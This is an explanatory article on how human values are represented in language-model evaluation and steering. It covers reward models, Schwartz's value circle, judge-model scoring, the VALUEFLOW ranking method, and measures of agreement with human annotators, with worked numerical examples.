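# Representing human values for language model evaluation and steering: single scores, several dimensions and dependence on context

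## What it means to represent a value for a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to whatever people type. Many of its replies involve human values, the broad goals and principles, such as security, pleasure or care for others, that guide people's choices across many situations. Researchers and developers often want to find out which values a model's replies express, and sometimes want to change them, for instance to suit a particular user. Both tasks require representing each value in a form that a computer can use. For example, someone must decide what counts as benevolence and how to record the amount before anyone can check whether one reply expresses more of it than another, or ask a model for slightly less. The representation may be a single number, a list of numbers, or a rule whose output depends on the situation.

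### One reply, recorded three ways

Suppose a person who has saved for years for an expensive watch asks a model whether to buy it or give the money to a charity that supports families in their neighbourhood. The model answers that the pleasure of the watch will fade, that the money would make a real difference to the families, and that the person should give most of it away.

The simplest way to represent this reply is a signed intensity score, a single number for how strongly a text supports (positive) or opposes (negative) one named value. On a scale from −10 to +10, the reply might score +6 for benevolence. A value vector has one number for each value in a chosen set, so it also records the reply's criticism of the watch as a negative score for hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure.

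Now suppose the person adds that they have debts, and that their partner will have to repay whatever they cannot. The advice to give the money away now seems less kind, because it leaves the partner with the bill. A context-dependent representation can reflect this, because it lets what a value requires, or how much weight it has, change with the situation. The other two records do not change if the scorer looks only at the reply.

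| Record of the same reply (illustrative numbers) | Before the debts come up | After |
|---|---|---|
| Signed intensity score | benevolence +6 | benevolence +6 |
| Value vector | benevolence +6, hedonism −4, security −2 | the same |
| Context-dependent score | benevolence +6 | benevolence +1 |

Users fairly often ask chatbots questions that put two values in tension. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

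### Values and preferences

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) defines a value as what a person considers important, a belief as what they take to be true, and a preference as what they choose over something else. In the savings case, choosing the charity over the watch is a preference, and one possible reason for it is a value, caring about the neighbours.

Mathematically, a preference is an ordering of two options, without the reasons behind it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that without those reasons, a system is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse. Suppose two people both choose to donate to a charity rather than buy a watch. One cares about the families the charity helps, and the other wants to see their name on the donors' wall. If the charity makes all gifts anonymous,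 the second person may well buy the watch instead. We could tell these people apart from a record of their values, but not from their original choices, which were the same.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a human decision in three steps, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. A person first judges each option separately by each relevant value, such as kindness, pleasantness or safety. They then weigh those judgments against one another, in a way that depends on the context, before choosing. On this account, the second step takes values as inputs and produces a preference. This step can fail. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, without considering them equal. A single number for each option cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal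 or one is larger.

### Two meanings of "scalar"

Work on values and language models uses the word "scalar", meaning a single number, in two senses. One is a signed intensity score, which always belongs to a named value. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), a system for scoring and steering values, uses scores of this kind from −10 to +10.

The other is a number for how good a reply is overall. Developers commonly obtain it from a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns one score, which they then use to train the first model. To build a reward model they collect pairs of replies in which a person, or another AI system, has picked the better one. They fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

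$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the replies, and $r$ is the reward. If the reply "give the money away" has a reward of 2 and "buy the watch" has a reward of 1, the formula predicts that a rater will pick the first with probability 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same prediction because only the difference matters. Training therefore establishes which of two replies should score higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it does not directly establish whether either reply is good, and adds that using the formula does not imply that human values are scalar.

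In practice developers read the number as general merit. The training recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, fits a reward model to human comparisons and treats its output as a proxy for the "quality" of a reply. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes what this compresses. Ideally the reward approximates a weighted sum,

$$r \approx w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots$$

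where each $z$ is the reply's standing on one dimension and each $w$ is that dimension's weight. Say there are two dimensions, benevolence and hedonism, each with a weight of 0.5. A reply at (+6, −4) gets a reward of 1, and so does a reply at (−4, +6), although the two give opposite advice. Nor can the training data settle the matter for any single pair, because the rater's label records which reply won and not which dimension decided it.

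Reward models can still be useful, even though a reward score does not show whether a reply expresses benevolence. People often find it easier to compare two replies than to score one, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that much of the appeal of reward functions comes from their compactness, which any practical replacement should keep.

### How alignment research has treated values

Alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has mostly used preferences to represent values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", yet 90% treated values as measurable. Preferences were used to represent them in 82% of the papers, while 9% started from principles. Some form of utility maximisation, the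 pursuit of the highest total on a single scale, appeared in 87%.

The sample probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat. Smart and colleagues began with four highly cited papers that helped to establish training on human preferences. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited those four, sorted them by citation count and kept the ones in which values were a central concern. Papers that cite those four are likely to use preferences. The annotation also involved judgment. Two reviewers annotated each paper, and they agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined "value", which is only modest agreement after allowing for chance (a mean kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed more often, 85.5% of the time, on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles. The review's finding that 53% of papers treat values as static deserves little weight,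 because the reviewers agreed on that question for only 51% of papers.

Newer work continues to blur the distinction. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines a model's values as the stable "preference structure" in its judgments across contexts, but also states that no single static vector describes those values accurately.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Scoring named values requires a list of them. The most widely used list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. His *Basic Human Values* derives ten values from three needs common to all human groups: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival of the group. Two decades after the original theory, *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues,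 2012) divided the same range of values into 19 narrower ones.

| Ten basic values | Goal | Nineteen narrower values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (public image) |
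| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Scores depend on how each value is defined. Benevolence in this scheme covers people with whom one has frequent contact, which is why the charity in the savings example helps neighbours. If it worked on another continent, a careful scorer would assign most of the score to universalism.

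Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motivation and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Two axes summarise the arrangement. On the first, power and achievement (self-enhancement) are opposite universalism and benevolence (self-transcendence). On the second, self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) are opposite security, conformity and tradition (conservation). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. People differ greatly in which values they put first, but much less in which values they find hard to pursue together.

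The theory treats the circle of values as a continuum, like the colour wheel, so the boundaries between values are a matter of convenience. Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle into 19 narrower values because the broad ones sometimes hid differences. In Italy, Spain and Germany, for instance, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the view that immigration does harm, but concern for one's own safety did not. A single security score would have combined these two concerns. The team tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries. The data supported treating the values as distinct and largely supported their order around the circle.

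An experiment similar to the savings question shows why the opposing value matters. Schwartz asked 90 people in Israel to fill in a values survey and then divide money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. Those who cooperated gave up a little so that the other person got the most. Of the people who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. In each of the other three groups, including people who rated both values high, between 35% and 43% did. The groups were small, but the gap is wide, and a benevolence score alone can't distinguish people who rated only benevolence high from those who rated both values high.

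The standard way to measure a person's values is the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes someone by what matters to them, such as a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things (an item for power). Respondents rate how much that person is like them, from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6), instead of rating the values directly. The original version has 40 portraits for the ten values. The later one has 57, three for each of the 19, and a person's score for a value is the average of its three ratings. Researchers usually then adjust the scores for how high the person's ratings are overall. The scores form a value profile, a record of what the person considers important.

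One attraction of Schwartz's scheme for work on language models is that it is descriptive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh note that no value in it is good or bad in itself, and that people differ only in how they rank the values. Smart and colleagues object that Schwartz treats values as fixed, universal categories inside individuals, whereas anthropologists find that values take their meaning from particular cultures and circumstances. If the anthropologists are right, the same label may mean different things in different places, and scoring the label more precisely would not help.

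Researchers on language models also often use the list of values from Moral Foundations Theory. The theory traces moral judgment to several intuitive concerns, each paired with its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation, and, in a later addition, liberty and oppression. The list covers a narrower range of values than Schwartz's circle. It includes care, which bears on the gift to the charity, but not the pleasure of owning the watch, so a vector of moral foundations would record only one side of the person's dilemma.

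### Judge models, evaluating and steering

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers usually use a judge model, a language model that they prompt to score or rank another model's text. For the savings reply, the prompt would contain a definition of benevolence, the reply, and a request to score the reply or rank it against other texts.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) notes that, in well-known early tests of language models as judges, the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. It also lists known faults: judges that compare two answers are affected by the order of the answers, tend to reward length, and favour text they wrote themselves. The 80% figure measures agreement about which answer people liked better, so it is weak evidence that a judge can recognise benevolence.

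Evaluating and steering run in opposite directions. To evaluate is to start from a text and arrive at a score. To steer is to start from a target score and get the model to produce a text that matches it, through the prompt, through changes to the model's internal activations, or through extra training. Kim and colleagues state the goal of steering formally. Given a question $x$, values $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and target strengths $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$, the model should produce a reply $y$ such that

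$$I(y \mid x, a_i) \approx \lambda_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $I$ is the measured intensity of a value in the reply. The definition makes steering depend on evaluating. If the judge that supplies $I$ mistakes flowery language for benevolence, a model can hit its target by writing flowery replies.

### Four tests for a format

A usable format should give repeatable scores. If one judge model gives the savings reply +6 for benevolence and another gives it −2, or if the score jumps when someone rewords the instructions, the score reflects the judge as much as the reply. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates the consistency of one judge over repeated trials from the agreement between different judges, and a judge can be consistent with itself but disagree with others. Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026)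 includes the correlation between judges' errors in its account of reliability.

Repeatability is not enough, since a rule that scores every text 0 is perfectly repeatable. The scores also have to agree with what human readers see in the text, and readers do not always agree with one another. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, showed people a social media post pointing out that not all disabilities are visible. Every annotator found a strong concern for equality and justice in the post, and none found tradition. They disagreed about humility, with some reading the post as a reminder not to judge too quickly. A designer can match scores for equality and justice, or for tradition, to the annotators' shared answer, but for humility has to choose between predicting the average reader's judgment and predicting a particular reader's.

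A score should also depend on the situation. It should change with relevant details, such as the debts or whether the reply comes from a financial adviser bound by professional norms, but not with irrelevant ones, such as the brand of the watch. Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. A score based only on the reply won't change with irrelevant details elsewhere in the conversation, but it can't reflect the debts either. A score based on the whole conversation may reflect the debts but also change with the brand.

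The last test is accurate steering. A developer who asks for mild benevolence should get a reply that scores as mildly benevolent, not one that urges giving everything away. It is harder to say what should happen to the other values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect that steering a reply toward one of Schwartz's values will also move it toward that value's neighbours on the circle and away from its opposites. A more benevolent answer to the savings question would then be less favourable to the watch, even if nobody had asked for that, and the developer has to decide in advance whether to count the change as an error.

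## Scoring how strongly a text supports or opposes one value

Anyone scoring texts for a value must first choose the labels, because later analysis can't recover distinctions the labels leave out. Work on values mostly uses four kinds of scale: a yes-or-no label for whether the value is present; three labels for support, neutrality and opposition; a scale from 1 to 6; and a signed scale from −10 to +10. The table applies each scale to four possible replies to the person choosing between a watch and a neighbourhood charity.

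| Scale for benevolence (illustrative scores) | "Give the families most of it" | "Give the families a little" | "Check that the watch is waterproof" | "Let the families fend for themselves" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present or absent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Support, neutral, oppose | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 to 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 to +10 | +6 | +2 | 0 | −7 |

The yes-or-no label treats the last two replies as the same, although one is about waterproofing and the other is unkind. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, used such labels to test whether a prompt could add a value to a model's replies. Their detector distinguished support, neutrality and opposition, but they counted only support as presence and merged the other two. When they asked a model for benevolent replies in 1,000 dialogues, 209 dialogues showed no benevolence either before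 or after the reply. That count doesn't show how many of the 209 replies were off the subject and how many were hostile. The merged label was adequate for measuring how often the value appeared, which was their question. Catching unkind replies requires separating opposition from neutrality, and Abbo and Belpaeme suggest adding an opposite, such as malevolence, as a separate value.

A scale from 1 to 6, like the one in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, measures degrees of support but not opposition. A person who doesn't care about wealth and a person who despises it will both say that a man who wants to be rich is "not like me at all". This suits a survey about what people find important, but on texts the same scale gives the lowest score both to a reply that ignores benevolence and to one that attacks it. Researchers who subtract a person's average rating from each score get some negative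 numbers, but a negative number means only that the value matters less to the person than their values do on average, not that the person opposes it.

### Two early systems with three labels

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi to predict how people judge everyday actions. Given a short description of an action, Delphi outputs a class (positive, neutral or negative) and a few words such as "it's rude". Its training data contains 1.7 million judgments from crowdworkers, including about 28,000 that pick the more morally acceptable of two actions. Details in the description can change the output. For example, Delphi outputs "wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

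*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi's predictions matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of new examples. The crowdworkers were mostly educated, white Americans, so the figure shows that a model can learn one population's labels.

Delphi's label doesn't refer to a named value, so it combines judgments of different kinds, as Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. Delphi labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "it's bad", which is a matter of health, and also gives a negative label to cleaning a toilet with a national flag, which is at least partly a matter of politics. Naming the value removes some of this confusion. If the question is whether drinking the soy milk supports or opposes benevolence, the sensible answer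 is neither. Talat and colleagues also object that Delphi labels short snippets with almost no context, and naming a value doesn't solve that problem.

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built *ValueNet* by searching a collection of everyday social situations for words connected with each of Schwartz's ten values. Four crowdworkers judged each situation against the value's definition, answering "yes", "no" or "unrelated", which were scored as +1, −1 and 0. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.48), and the team kept only the 21,374 situations on which at least three of the four agreed. ValueNet therefore contains fairly clear cases, and a method that does well on it may do worse on texts that divide readers.

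Because neutral examples were scarce, Qiu and colleagues also released a version that counts situations the workers disagreed about as "unrelated". A zero in that version can mean either that a situation has nothing to do with the value or that the workers disagreed about it.

They also trained models on these labels to output any number between −1 and 1. The training minimised squared error, so the best output is the average of the labels that the text might have. If a text is equally likely to have the label +1 or 0, the best output is 0.5, even if the support, when present, is very strong. An output of 0.5 therefore doesn't indicate mild support. The output mixes the direction of the text with the model's uncertainty, and it can't measure strength because the workers didn't record it.

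### Direct ratings from judge models

A scale with more steps can record strength if scorers use the steps consistently. The simplest method is to ask a judge model for a number from −10 to +10. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Kim and colleagues show that five models rated the text "Stealing bread for my father who is going to starve" −10, −8, 0, 7 and 10 for benevolence. Some of the models probably scored the theft and others the care for the father.

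To find out how common such disagreement is, Kim and colleagues sampled 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value and had several models score them. They compared direct ratings with scores derived from rankings, in which the model only puts texts in order.

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models' scores for the same text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Gap between the highest and lowest score for the same text, in points | 7.1 | 2.8 |
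| Share of texts where the sign changed between models | 48% | 29% |
| Change in score after rewording the prompt, in points | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Sign agrees with the ValueNet label | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Order of two texts agrees with their ValueNet labels | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking does better on every measure, but the sixfold fall in variance probably overstates the gain. Halving every score would cut the variance to a quarter without making any judge more consistent. The models in the bread example used both ends of the scale, but ranking scores are rescaled so that only the most extreme texts reach the ends, which may leave most texts nearer the middle. A narrower spread doesn't affect the measures that depend only on sign or order, and those improved by less.

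Averaging may also explain part of the difference, since a ranking score combines many comparisons and a direct rating is a single number. Averaging thirty direct ratings of the same text would also give steadier scores, so a fair test would use the same number of calls to the judge for both methods.

Agreement between models also rose faster than accuracy. The share of texts with a change of sign fell by two fifths, while the share of signs that contradicted ValueNet fell by only a quarter, from 17.5% to 13.2%. Some of the new agreement may therefore come from models making the same mistakes.

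The accuracy figures have a further limit. ValueNet has only three labels, so it can confirm that a supporting text ranks above an opposing one, but it has nothing to say about whether a text at +8 supports the value more than a text at +4. (A separate study with human raters addresses that question.)

Even with ranking, models disagreed about the sign of the score for nearly three texts in ten, and rewording the prompt changed a score by 2.3 points on average. A difference of one or two points between scores from different prompts is therefore weak evidence that the texts differ. Kim and colleagues designed the ranking method they tested, so a comparison by another team would be valuable. Still, ranking improved the results on sign, order and variance, so on present evidence it is the better choice when the extra calls are affordable.

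### Building a scale from comparisons

Two judges may disagree about whether a text deserves +3 or +7 for benevolence but still agree that it is more benevolent than another text. VALUEFLOW relies on this kind of agreement. Kim and colleagues first used only comparisons to build a database of scored texts, then scored new replies by ranking them against texts from the database.

The database covers 32 values from four theories, including Schwartz's. For each value, the team gathered up to 10,000 short texts from existing datasets. They first took texts already labelled for that value, then filled the remaining places with randomly chosen texts, keeping the numbers of supporting and opposing texts roughly equal.

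They then showed judge models two texts at a time, with the value's definition, and asked which text supports the value more strongly. If one text opposed the value and the other was unrelated to it, they instructed the judge to choose the unrelated one. They compared each text with 30 others chosen at random, which comes to about 300,000 comparisons for a value with a full pool. The five judge models included Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

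To turn the comparisons into scores, the team used the Plackett–Luce model, a statistical model of how rankings arise from underlying scores:

$$P(\pi \mid \theta) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{\theta_{\pi_j}}}{\sum_{l=j}^{k} e^{\theta_{\pi_l}}}$$

Here $\pi$ is an order of $k$ texts, $\pi_j$ is the text in place $j$, and $\theta$ is the underlying score of each text. The formula describes a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the most supportive text from the whole set, then the most supportive of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, a text's chance is its own $e^{\theta}$ divided by the total for all the texts still in play. For three texts with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance that the judge puts them in exactly that order is

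$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} \approx 0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.49.$$

With only two texts, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model that developers use for reward models.

Fitting works in the opposite direction, finding the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely. A program starts with nearly equal scores and adjusts them repeatedly. Each win raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the change is larger when the current scores made that win less likely. A win that had a 50% chance under the current scores changes them five times as much as one that had a 90% chance.

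As with rewards, only the differences between the fitted scores matter. The scale still needs a zero and a unit. Kim and colleagues tried three ways of supplying them and found this one the most stable:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat{s}_i = 10 \cdot \frac{z_i}{\max_j |z_j|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the fitted score of text $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the pool. The standard deviation cancels out in the second step, so the calculation is equivalent to subtracting the mean, dividing by the largest distance from it and multiplying by 10. The text furthest from the mean therefore gets +10 or −10. For example, five texts with fitted scores of 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1 have a mean of 1 and a largest distance of 2, so their final scores are +10, +5, 0, −5 and −10.

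Finally, seven models check whether each score is plausible. If at least two flag a score as implausible, human raters provide another, and the database records the average of the two. The database contains 320,000 combinations of a text, a value and a score. The team allows its use only for non-commercial research because some source datasets restrict commercial use.

Steadier scores don't guarantee that the judges applied the definition, because they can all make the same mistake. For benevolence, the database scores "Rescuing people from concentration camps" at +8.5 and a text about failing to help an old lady up at −7.5. Neither text mentions anyone close to the person acting, so on Schwartz's account both fit universalism at least as well. The judges seem to have used the everyday meaning of benevolence.

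### Scoring a new reply

To score a new reply, Kim and colleagues put it in a window with five anchor texts from the database. They divide the scale into five bands and draw one anchor from each, so that every window spans the range. A judge model then orders the six texts from most supportive of the value to most opposing. They do this three times, with a fresh draw of anchors each time. The anchors keep their database scores, so the reply's score, $u$, is the only unknown.

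Suppose the reply is the advice to give most of the savings to the families, and the five anchors stand at +8, +4, 0, −4 and −8. The judge ranks the reply below the anchor at +8 and above the anchor at +4. In the Plackett–Luce formula, only the stages at which the reply is still in play depend on $u$. There are two of them here: the judge picks the +8 anchor over everything else, and then picks the reply over the remaining four anchors. The likelihood of the ranking is therefore proportional to

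$$L(u) = \frac{e^8}{e^8 + e^u + C} \times \frac{e^u}{e^u + C}, \qquad C = e^4 + e^0 + e^{-4} + e^{-8} \approx 55.6.$$

The higher $u$ is, the more likely the reply is to beat the +4 anchor and the less likely it is to lose to the +8 anchor.

| Candidate score for the reply | +4 | +5 | +6 | +7 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L(u)$ | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

To find the exact peak, take the logarithm of $L(u)$, differentiate it and set the result to zero. This gives

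$$e^{2u} = C\,(e^8 + C) \approx 55.6 \times 3{,}037 \approx 168{,}900,$$

$$u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(168{,}900) \approx 6.02.$$

The likeliest score is about +6.0, almost exactly halfway between the two neighbouring anchors. (The full method then applies a further adjustment for each value, which this example omits.)

With three windows, the program multiplies the three likelihoods and finds the score at which their product is highest. If all three windows contained the same anchors and gave the same order, the score would stay at +6.02. But if one of them put the reply just below the +4 anchor, the score would drop to about +4.6. Under the formula, a text at +6 loses to a text at +4 only 12% of the time, so even one such loss is strong evidence against a score of +6.

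If the reply beats every anchor in every window, the likelihood has no peak, because a higher $u$ always fits better. The program then assigns the score of the highest anchor that the reply was compared with. If the reply loses to every anchor, the program assigns a score just below the lowest anchor's.

In this procedure, the judge compares rather different kinds of text. The anchors are mostly short descriptions of actions, while the replies in the team's experiments are advice or decisions of up to 100 words. It isn't obvious whether advice to donate one's savings should rank above or below a description of someone saving a life. The scoring algorithm also uses only the reply, the value and the anchors, not the user's question. If the user mentioned their debts only in the question, that information could not change the score.

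### What zero means

Zero is supposed to mean neutral on the −10 to +10 scale, but the rescaling puts zero at the average of the text pool. Among the five texts with fitted scores of 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, the text with a fitted score of 2 gets a final score of +5. If two very supportive texts replace the two lowest, the fitted scores become 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The average rises to 3, and the same text gets −5. It now appears to oppose the value, although neither the text nor its gap to the texts that stayed in the pool has changed.

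Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by balancing the numbers of supporting and opposing texts. Some risk remains because the supporting texts may support the value more strongly than the opposing texts oppose it, which would leave the average on the supportive side. The plausibility check may catch some of the resulting errors, since its instructions to models and human raters define zero as neutral. But the check relies on models to judge absolute scores, which they do inconsistently.

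The problem gets worse when someone extends the method to a new list of values. Kim and colleagues did this for Buddhist ethics, with values such as mindfulness and non-attachment, and drew texts from an online forum about Buddhism. These texts probably support mindfulness more often than they oppose it. Unless the team could find enough opposing texts to balance them, a text unrelated to mindfulness would score below zero. A user can test for this by scoring a few texts that are clearly unrelated to the value, such as a bus timetable. If they score −3, that is the neutral point for that value.

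Even with a correct neutral point, a text unrelated to a value would score about the same as one that both supports and opposes it. For example, one reply might be about the watch's battery, while another tells the person to help the neighbours generously but hide the expense from their partner. The first has nothing to do with benevolence. The second is kind to some people close to the person and unkind to another. A judge that weighs the two sides equally would put both replies near the middle of the ranking. VALUEFLOW's prompt places unrelated texts below supporting texts and above opposing ones, but it has no rule for texts that both support and oppose the value. A single number can't distinguish the two replies, which matters to anyone looking for advice that harms someone. Separately recording how much the text involves the value would solve this.

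Scores for different values also use different zeros and units. Kim and colleagues fit the Plackett–Luce model separately for each value, and the most extreme text in each pool sets the size of a point. A reply that scores +6 for benevolence and +3 for hedonism doesn't necessarily support benevolence more strongly, let alone twice as strongly. The hedonism pool might contain one extremely hedonistic text that compresses the other scores. Kim and colleagues warn against reading the scores as one scale that all values share. A safe comparison is between two texts on the same value, such as a model's replies before and after a change to the prompt.

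### Choosing judges and window sizes

Kim and colleagues measured position bias, the effect of the order of the texts on a judge's choice, by randomly swapping the order of pairs. An unbiased judge should then choose each position about half the time. Several models clearly deviated from this. Gemma 3 27B came closest, and the team made it the default judge for new replies. Gemma is also one of the ten models whose replies they later scored, and judges' known tendency to favour their own writing might affect those results.

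Randomly swapping the order of texts stops position bias from favouring any particular text, but judges with a strong position bias still make texts look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge prefers text A to text B 90% of the time when judging on content, but in 30% of pairs picks whichever text comes first. With random order, A wins 78% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5$), and the fitted gap between the two texts shrinks from 2.2 to 1.3 units.

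The best window size depends on the task. For building the database, Kim and colleagues compared pairs with windows of five texts while holding the total amount of comparison fixed. Pairs produced orders that matched ValueNet more often, and accuracy stopped improving at about 30 comparisons per text. For scoring a new reply, larger windows work better. Each call with a window of six compares the reply with five anchors instead of the one in a pair, so three calls yield fifteen comparisons. In the team's tests, windows of six reached a stable score faster than pairs did.

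They also varied the settings one at a time. With three windows, scores were stable once each window held at least four texts. With six texts in a window, going beyond two windows typically changed the score by less than 0.3 points. Drawing one anchor from each band, or using the same panel every time, gave stable scores after two or three windows, while drawing anchors at random took four or five. At the default setting, scores were within one point of those from a much longer run.

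These results concern how repeatable scores are with a given judge. A judge that always ranked longer replies higher would produce equally stable scores. Adding windows can remove an error of up to about a point, whereas rewording the prompt moved ranking scores by 2.3 points on average. Someone who can make more calls would probably gain more by averaging over several wordings and judges than by adding windows.

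### Cycles and the limits of one dimension

Judges sometimes prefer text A to text B, B to C, and C to A. No set of single scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself. The Plackett–Luce model also assumes that the odds of preferring one text to another don't depend on the other texts in the window, and judges violate that assumption too.

Kim and colleagues argue that neither problem is serious for their purpose, because they want to score strength and don't need a ranking free of contradictions. In their view, cycles typically arise among texts of similar strength, where small influences can change a judge's choice. The Plackett–Luce model suits that case, because if A, B and C each win once and lose once, their best-fitting scores are equal. Kim and colleagues also expect local contradictions to average out over hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

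The defence works for cycles that come from near-ties, but a cycle can also arise because judges compare different things in different pairs. Three replies to the savings question could produce such a cycle. One tells the person to give all the money to the families, another to give a little and visit them every week, and a third to keep the money so that their partner will not have to repay the debts. A judge might prefer the large gift to the visits because it does more for the families, prefer the visits to keeping the money because they at least help the neighbours, and prefer keeping the money to the large gift because it protects the partner. The model would give all three replies the same benevolence score, even though they are benevolent towards different people and in different ways.

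Data could show how often this happens. If cycles come mostly from near-ties, the texts in them should have similar scores when each is compared with many other texts, and the cycles should change when the judge repeats the comparisons. If the same cycles keep returning, the judges are probably using more than one standard. Kim and colleagues make a claim about what cycles typically are, and a count of these cases would strengthen their argument.

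They say they chose a single score for interpretability and stability, accepting that it leaves something out, and they name richer representations that respond to context as future work. They also acknowledge that their method needs more calls to the judge. Scoring one reply on all ten of Schwartz's basic values takes thirty calls at the default setting, each with six texts, while direct ratings take ten calls.

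## Checking the scores against human readers

A judge model's scores are hard to check against human readings of the same texts because people often disagree about which values a text expresses. The same judge can also look better or worse than a typical reader depending on how researchers measure agreement.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the share of texts that two readers label the same way, but chance alone can make this share high. If two readers each label 90% of texts "no benevolence" at random, they will still agree on 82% of them ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

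$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. If the two readers agree on 91% of texts and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is $(0.91 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.5$.

In its basic form, kappa counts all disagreements equally, so "supports" against "neutral" counts as much as "supports" against "opposes". It also fails when readers give almost every item the same label. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), two annotators checked 202 rewritten scenarios and, on one criterion, both gave every scenario the same label. Observed agreement and chance agreement were both 100%, so kappa was undefined because its formula divided zero by zero.

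When a person scores a post on all 19 of Schwartz's narrower values, the scores also rank the values. Spearman correlation measures how closely that ranking matches someone else's. If one reader scores three values 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. Ignoring the size of the scores helps when people use the scale differently, but it also hides any real disagreement about how strongly the post expresses each value.

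Spearman correlation can also make agreement look worse than it is. Suppose two readers each find one value in a post, but not the same one. They agree that the other 17 values are absent, yet their correlation is −1/18, slightly below the zero expected for unrelated scores. If neither reader finds any value, the correlation is undefined. Epstein and colleagues had to exclude such cases, and they advise using their correlations to compare methods, not as absolute measures of quality.

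The third common measure, mean absolute error, is the average distance in points between a score and a target. The target is usually the average of several readers' scores. Unlike Spearman correlation, this measure accounts for strength, but the target may be a score that no reader gave.

### A thousand readers of social media posts

Epstein and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 people in the United States, then asked 1,079 Americans to score 30 posts each, from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. This produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, with a median of six readers per post. Participants first practised on four invented posts with clear answers, then took a four-post test. Those who got fewer than two posts right could not continue.

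Even so, agreement was low. The table shows how well one person's scores for a post correlated with other scores for the same post.

| Compared with one person's scores | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no examples in the prompt | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after extra training on readers' average scores | 0.294 |
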